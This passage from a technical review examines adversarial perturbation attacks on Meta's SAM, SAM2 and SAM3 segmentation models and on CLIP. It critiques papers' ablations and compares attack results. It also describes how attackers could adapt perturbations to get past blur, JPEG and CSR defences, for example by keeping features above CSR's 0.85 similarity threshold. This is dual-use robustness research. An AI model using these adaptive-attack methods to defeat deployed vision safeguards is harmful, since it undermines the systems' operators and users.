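| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 0.694 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| ControlNet | 0.678 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| SDXL | 0.828 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| RePaint | 0.681 | 0.967 | 0.961 |
| LaMa | 0.483 | 0.965 | 0.954 |

Both protective methods far outperform the ordinary detectors, as expected, since they can prepare the image in advance. The blank canvas is slightly better than the other protective method on three tools and slightly worse on the other two. That's impressive for a method that requires no training, and it shows that SAM's response to an edit can be precise enough to locate the edit.

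On six older collections of forgeries, the method's F1 scores ranged only from 0.31 to 0.81, although they matched or exceeded EditGuard's on every one. If the canvas is blank, it's hard to see why older kinds of edits would be so much less visible than AI-generated ones. The difference may come from the test procedure, because these collections consist largely of finished forgeries and the method has to protect a photograph before anyone edits it. Song and colleagues say they protected the images first, but they don't explain how they then recreated the forgeries.

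The paper also doesn't test the protection against a forger who knows about it. SAM is public, so a forger could edit the photograph and then run the same attack on the result to make a new blank canvas. A watermark with a secret key would be harder to replace. The main tables don't report image quality, although the protection is supposed to be invisible and its perturbation budget of 16/255 is larger than DarkSAM's.

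### What the ablation leaves open

The evidence for the frequency components comes from four rows of results. "Stealth loss" combines the edge loss and the similarity term, and "spectral optimisation" combines the gradient filter, the momentum and the step schedule.

| Squared-error loss | Stealth loss | Spectral optimisation | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.352 | 0.378 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.934 | 0.928 |
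| Yes | No | Yes | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.964 | 0.955 |

Song and colleagues conclude that leaving out frequency-aware optimisation reduces effectiveness "to the level of unprotected images", but the table doesn't support this. The row with an F1 of 0.352 has no perturbation, and removing either frequency component worsens F1 by only about 0.03. No row uses the squared-error loss alone, the standard attack that the frequency components are supposed to improve.

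We can only guess the score in the missing row. If the gains from the two components add up, the squared-error loss alone would reach 0.934 + 0.931 − 0.964 = 0.901, and an ordinary flattening attack would account for most of the result. But if either component can substitute for the other, the score without both could be much lower, and the claim might be true.

The full method still outperforms the partial ones, nearly halving the remaining shortfall from a perfect score. But part of that gain may be unrelated to frequency. Removing the spectral optimisation also removes the momentum, which often improves attacks by itself, and removing the stealth loss removes both the edge loss and the similarity term. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, which matters for differences of 0.03 because each attack starts from random noise.

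The unprotected row lists an F1 of 0.352 and an IoU of 0.378, which is impossible unless the two columns use different definitions or one contains an error. For any pair of masks, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is never smaller than the IoU, so the average F1 over many images can't be smaller than the average IoU either. The baseline F1 is also easy to reach. If edits cover 21% of each image, a detector that marks every pixel as edited gets an F1 of about 0.35.

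Even a complete table of F1 scores would measure leftover contours only indirectly. If the edited region differs from the canvas by 20 and the contours differ from it by 3, Otsu's method can separate the edit with an F1 of 1 while every contour remains visible in the confidence map. F1 can be low even on a perfectly flat canvas if SAM fails to detect the edit.

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on contours in example images that compare results with and without frequency-aware optimisation. Without it, the method wrongly marks some detailed areas as edited, and adding it largely removes these false detections. We would expect this if the frequency components suppress contours, but a few examples can't show how often it happens. The variance of the confidence map before any editing would measure flatness directly, and computing it separately near edges and away from them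 would show where the frequency components help.

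## Whether the gains hold on newer models and after filtering

DarkSAM and the blank-canvas method both target the original SAM. Meta's two successors work differently, and several groups have since tested DarkSAM on them. In practice, a perturbation may also have to still work after ordinary image processing, such as JPEG compression.

### How SAM2 remembers an object

SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user gives one prompt, usually on the first frame, and the model follows the object through the rest of the video. It keeps the prompt throughout and stores features from recent frames in a memory bank. For each new frame, an attention module combines the frame's features with the stored ones before the decoder computes a mask.

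Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) point out in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* that video object segmentation models build each memory from the frame's features and its unthresholded mask scores. Leftover contours therefore matter more in video, because even those below the threshold enter the memory, and the model may find the object again in a later frame. In one of the paper's examples, the object stays faintly visible in the memory after an attack has emptied the mask.

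### DarkSAM against SAM2

*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with DarkSAM, reports the first of these tests. It ran DarkSAM on two video datasets with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The attack reduced SAM's performance by 98.25% of its original level, but SAM2's by only 22.26%. Computing the perturbation on a video's first frame and adding it to every frame also did little damage, even with a budget of 32/255.

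Zhou, Hu and colleagues attribute SAM2's resistance mainly to the stored prompt and the memory bank. When they attacked a single frame in the middle of a video, the mask hardly changed. Disturbing the earlier frames, whose features fill the memory bank, damaged the mask noticeably more.

They then developed their own universal attack, UAP-SAM2, and compared it with older attacks that they had made universal and recomputed for SAM2. The table shows SAM2's mIoU under each attack, averaged over three datasets. Without an attack, SAM2 scores above 76%. The still images are single frames from the same videos, and "clicks" and "boxes" are the prompts used to compute the perturbation. UAD attacks only the encoder's features, so it needs no prompts.

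| Attack | Video, clicks | Video, boxes | Still images, clicks | Still images, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal PGD | 49.0 | 61.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| UAD | 52.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| DarkSAM | 58.8 | 62.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.7 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 52.7 |

DarkSAM did less damage than universal PGD in all twelve combinations of dataset, task and prompt behind these averages, although it had beaten universal PGD by at least 60 percentage points on the original SAM.

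The results on still images also cast doubt on the explanation based on memory. SAM2 has no earlier frames to remember when it segments a single image, yet DarkSAM was about as weak on still images as on video. SAM2's encoder and training data probably explain much of this weakness, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues mention both as possible causes.

### Text prompts and the presence score in SAM3

SAM3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "red car", and tries to find every matching object in the picture. It proposes a set of candidate masks and gives candidate $i$ the score

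$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor measures how well the candidate matches the phrase. The second, the presence score, is the same for all candidates and measures whether the picture contains such an object at all.

Suppose a candidate has a match score of 0.9 and the presence score is 0.95. Their product is 0.855, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the presence score to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45 and SAM3 discards the mask. No other candidate can pass, however well it matches. An attack can therefore remove an object from SAM3's output without changing the outline of its mask.

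### Conflicting results on SAM3

Wang, Zhang and Yang (August 2026) introduced UCD, a universal attack on this text-prompted task, in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*. They computed each perturbation on 100 images, with up to four noun phrases per image and a budget of 8/255. They then tested it on 100 images from each of five datasets, repeating the sampling three times.

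The table gives average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds every object with a well-fitting mask and ranks correct masks above wrong ones. The last column, cgF1, also accounts for whether the model detects when an object is absent. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 50.24 |
| Universal PGD | 57.75 | 46.00 |
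| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 46.20 |
| Cross-prompt attack from *Robust SAM* | 47.54 | 28.44 |
| GRAT | 21.76 | 22.24 |
| UCD | 18.73 | 20.49 |

DarkSAM had no measurable effect. However, Wang and colleagues adapted the older attacks themselves and ran each for only one pass through the 100 images, with two updates per image. Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that UAP-SAM2 took about ten iterations to level off, so one pass may have been too short for some of these attacks.

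The budget may also have hurt DarkSAM, which was designed for 10/255. UCD's own strength rises sharply with the budget, leaving an AP of 56.73 at 4/255, 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255. An attack that needs a somewhat larger budget could therefore look useless at 8/255.

Shen and colleagues got a very different result with DarkSAM on SAM3. They computed the perturbation on a large set of training videos, with ten passes and a budget of 10/255. The table shows the results for tracking objects in the DAVIS17 videos, where the user marks the object on the first frame with a complete mask, a click or a box. The score averages the IoU and a measure of how well the boundaries match. AUV is the attack Shen and colleagues propose.

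| Attack | Mask | Click | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Universal PGD | 64.1 | 21.5 | 57.4 |
| DarkSAM | 58.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 |
| AUV | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

DarkSAM beat universal PGD in 11 of 12 cases across four video datasets and the three kinds of prompt, usually by a few points. It also worked with text prompts, lowering cgF1 on three video collections from 29.3 to 4.0, 50.2 to 10.7 and 33.5 to 12.4. Text prompts alone therefore can't explain its failure in the August study. The short optimisation and smaller budget are more likely reasons, although one study used still images and the other used video.

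As on the original SAM, DarkSAM's advantage over universal PGD doesn't show that its frequency loss helps, because the two attacks differ in other ways too.

### What the stronger attacks target

UCD combines several losses. One attacks the encoder by moving the image's features away from their original values. The others lower the highest candidate scores, shrink the remaining masks and reduce their overlap with the original ones. When Wang and colleagues removed one loss at a time, the attack weakened most without the encoder loss. As in the original SAM, the image's features don't depend on the prompt, so the damage can extend to phrases the attacker never tried.

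GRAT's results also suggest that features matter. GRAT (the "gradient-robust" attack) is an older method that uses SAM's own encoder to attack models built on SAM. Although it wasn't designed for SAM3, it came within about 3 points of UCD's mask AP.

The choice of score also mattered. UCD left an AP of 37.45 when it targeted only the match between candidates and the phrase, 57.34 when it targeted only presence, and 18.73 when it targeted their product. Attacking the presence score alone achieved almost nothing, even though that score can block every candidate at once. Using one phrase per training image instead of four also made a large difference, leaving an AP of 46.00 after the attack.

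*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on these scores. Its attack pushes both the overall presence score and the scores of individual candidates towards a low target. Each step uses the text, click and box prompts that make the model most confident, so that the perturbation has to work against the hardest cases. With text prompts on video, the attack reduced SAM3's mIoU from 68.48% to 0.00%. It was less effective with box prompts, reducing mIoU from 88.28% to 39.62% on one of the video datasets.

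Attacks on video also try to break the consistency between frames. UAP-SAM2 does this by making the encoder's features for consecutive frames less similar. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), a paper on attacking SAM2-based trackers, reports that UAP-SAM2 was the only one of four direct studies of SAM2 with an explicit temporal objective, and that this objective doesn't account for what the memory has accumulated.

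AUV targets the memory itself. It first makes the stored memory of the object resemble the memory of an empty background. In later frames, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{hwc}\sum_{x,y}\|A(x,y) - \bar{A}\|^2$$

where $A$ is the feature map after the model has combined it with the memory, $\bar{A}$ is its average over all locations, and $h$, $w$ and $c$ are the map's height, width and number of channels. The loss is zero when every location has the same features. This is flattening, applied to features instead of scores, and it uses no frequency term. With a mask prompt on DAVIS17, AUV at least halved the score in 89.2% of the frames that SAM3 normally tracks, compared with 33.5% for DarkSAM. Shen and colleagues don't measure how flat the final confidence map is, so the loss may still leave some contours.

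*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* compares attacks on models built from the original SAM. Its attack, VeSCA, uses only SAM's encoder. For each image, it looks for groups of four perturbed versions whose weighted averages also mislead the encoder, then picks one of these averages at random. Searching for a whole region of successful perturbations, rather than a single one, is meant to make the attack more likely to work on other models. On a shadow-detection model, the error rate was 1.0 without an attack, 1.4 under Attack-SAM, 12.0 under GRAT and 13.2 under VeSCA.

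Much of VeSCA's strength comes from its first step, which moves the image's features towards the average for 40 pictures from SAM's training data. In one comparison, adding this step raised the error from 6.0 to 11.5. Like the attacks on SAM2 and SAM3, VeSCA has no frequency term, and the paper doesn't compare it with a frequency-aware attack.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of frequency on a newer model. In each one, the people proposing a new attack also adapted the competing attacks, and they compared complete methods that differ in many ways. A cleaner test would add DarkSAM's frequency loss to UCD or AUV and compare the result with the reversed loss at the same budget.

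### Why processing weakens fine perturbations

A simple blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It multiplies the strength of a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$\cos^2(\pi f)$$

The blur completely removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, halves the strength of one that repeats every 4 pixels, and preserves 96% of the strength of one that repeats every 16. Since photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, a blur can remove much of a fine perturbation while leaving the main shapes recognisable. It also softens real edges, which harms a segmentation model more than a classifier.

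Resizing has a similar effect. An image shrunk from 1024 to 512 pixels can't hold any pattern that repeats more often than every 4 of the original pixels. DarkSAM's frequency loss rewards changes in the HH sub-band, which mainly contains such patterns, so most of that part of the perturbation is gone by the time SAM enlarges the image again.

JPEG compression uses larger rounding steps for finer patterns. In a commonly used table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121 at medium quality. A perturbation that adds 20 to a coefficient survives in full if the step is 10, but it is rounded away if the step is 100 and the original coefficient is zero, as in a smooth area.

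In a detailed area, rounding can also enlarge a change. If the original coefficients are spread evenly between multiples of 100, adding 20 to each makes one in five round to the next multiple, so those coefficients change by 100 instead of 20. JPEG therefore removes fine perturbations well from a clear sky, but it can leave or even enlarge them in gravel and along edges.

Even halving a perturbation's strength might remove most of its effect on SAM3, since UCD was almost harmless at half its usual budget. With the blank-canvas method, if a website shrinks or compresses the owner's photograph, SAM may start to segment untouched objects again, and the detector could mark them as edits.

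### Defence tests on SAM and CLIP

The tests in the newer SAM papers reveal little about the effects of compression or blurring. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tried two image distortions, simulated splashes on the lens and changes in colour saturation, but neither specifically removes high frequencies. Both made SAM2 worse on clean videos but hardly changed its score under the UAP-SAM2 attack. Removing some of the network's weights didn't help much either. Wang and colleagues left out image distortions because these can damage clean performance enough to obscure whether the defence works.

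The most detailed recent measurements come from a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blurred clean and attacked images by increasing amounts and recorded how much CLIP's features changed. The features changed gradually for clean images and images with random noise, but abruptly for attacked images.

Their defence, CSR, uses this difference in three steps:

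1. Blur the image and compare CLIP's features before and after, using cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is at least 0.85, accept the image unchanged.
3. Otherwise, compute a small counter-perturbation that moves the features towards those of the blurred copy and away from those of the suspicious image.

The blurred copy thus serves as a guide, and CLIP still receives an image with its fine detail.

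On 16 classification datasets, ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255 reduced average accuracy from 63.6% to about 1%. A plain low-pass filter raised accuracy on attacked images to 34.5% but lowered it on clean images to 56.7%. CSR reached 58.1% on attacked images and 62.9% on clean ones. The gap was larger against a stronger attack at 4/255. On the general object datasets, the filter reached 30.8% and CSR 66.4%.

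Nie and colleagues also tested CSR on a segmentation method that labels each pixel using CLIP's features. On 3,000 images, an attack on the encoder with a budget of 4/255 reduced mIoU from 37.7% to 20.8%, and CSR restored it to 37.5%. This is encouraging, but the model is much less accurate than a dedicated segmentation network, and the attack targeted the image's features instead of its label map.

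They explain the results by saying that CLIP is especially sensitive to middle and high frequencies. As evidence, they report that these frequencies contain 89% to 90% of the gradient's energy in three versions of CLIP, and 95% in a version that takes larger images. These shares depend on where the low band ends. If it is a circle of radius 40, like the filter in their defence, it covers 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5% in a 336-pixel one. A gradient with its energy spread evenly would then have 90% and 95.5% of it outside the low band, almost exactly what they measured. Yin and colleagues found a similarly even spread in PGD perturbations against an ordinary classifier.

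The defence can work without a special sensitivity to high frequencies. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly across frequencies and nearly all of a photograph's energy is in the low band, a low-pass filter removes far more of the perturbation than of the photograph. The Wiener filter that Kapoor and colleagues used for street scenes relies on the same difference.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that sensitivity differs between the two bands. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage to CLIP as a high-frequency attack did with 2/255. This supports the suspicion that a budget of 8/255 was too large to reveal a difference between the bands on Qwen3-VL. However, the low band contains fewer frequencies, so part of the difference on CLIP may come from the low-frequency attack having fewer patterns to choose from.

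CSR failed against an attack that changes an image's colours globally, for example by making every mid-green a little yellower. Accuracy was 2.2% without the defence and 3.7% with it. The change follows the image's own regions, so it survives blurring and also affects the copy that CSR uses as a guide. This result shows that CSR depends on the perturbation being mostly outside the low frequencies. It doesn't show that PGD could defeat CSR within 4/255, because the colour attack has a different limit from PGD's small per-pixel budget.

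### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who expects a filter can include it in the calculation. If $G$ is a blur, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the blurred image:

$$\nabla_x L(Gx) = G^T\,\nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z=Gx}$$

The factor $G^T$ weakens the frequencies that the blur would remove, so more of the perturbation falls in the frequencies that get through. A sign step brings back some of the weakened frequencies, but the blur then removes them. For JPEG, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as AdvDrop does. If the filter strength is unknown, the attacker can average the gradients over several strengths.

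Nie and colleagues describe attacks that compute each perturbation against CLIP alone, and they apply CSR afterwards. An attacker could adapt to CSR by adding a loss that keeps the features of the image and its blurred copy similar. If their similarity stayed above 0.85, CSR would accept the image without correcting it.

Some of CSR's results look too good because the attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the image, so pushing it back can reveal the answer even where CLIP was originally wrong. On a dataset of aircraft, accuracy was 31.2% on attacked images and 22.7% on clean ones. On ImageNet, CSR's accuracy was about 48% to 50% against an attack that didn't use labels, compared with 60% against one that did. The segmentation test used an attack without labels, so this problem doesn't affect it.

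Adapting to a filter weakens an attack, because the attacker has to give up some frequencies. On CLIP, the attack seems to become much weaker, judging by the eightfold difference in perturbation budget. The effect was small on the defended classifiers that Sharma and colleagues attacked at 16/255, since low-frequency perturbations passed through the preprocessing almost unhindered. None of the studies discussed here measured this effect for SAM. Measuring it would show whether a filter blocks attacks on SAM or only forces attackers to use a larger budget.

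A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained the part of SAM3 that scores candidates, using a mixture of clean and attacked images. The original UCD perturbation still reduced the retrained model's mask AP to 20.84, but a perturbation recomputed for that model reduced it only to 32.28. An attacker who knows the model could have used the old perturbation, so the higher figure reflects a poor search rather than extra robustness.

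*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines wavelet filtering with adversarial training in a defence designed to withstand attackers who adapt to it. The attacks are printed patterns that make a person invisible to a detector. These patterns contain large blocks of colour, so denoising methods that clean only the high frequencies are unlikely to remove them. The defence applies a wavelet transform at several levels and blurs places where the detail is unusually strong at any level. An attacker can respond by making the pattern fainter, but adversarial training has already prepared the detector for faint perturbations. Against attacks adapted to the defence, the combination scored more than 21 percentage points higher in average precision than earlier defences.

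The wavelet step wouldn't transfer directly to the small perturbations used against SAM. A change of 8 or 10 grey levels is weaker than the detail in many ordinary textures, so a threshold low enough to detect it would also blur gravel, hair and object outlines. Adversarial training doesn't have this drawback, and the results on medical scans suggest it should include frequency attacks as well as PGD.
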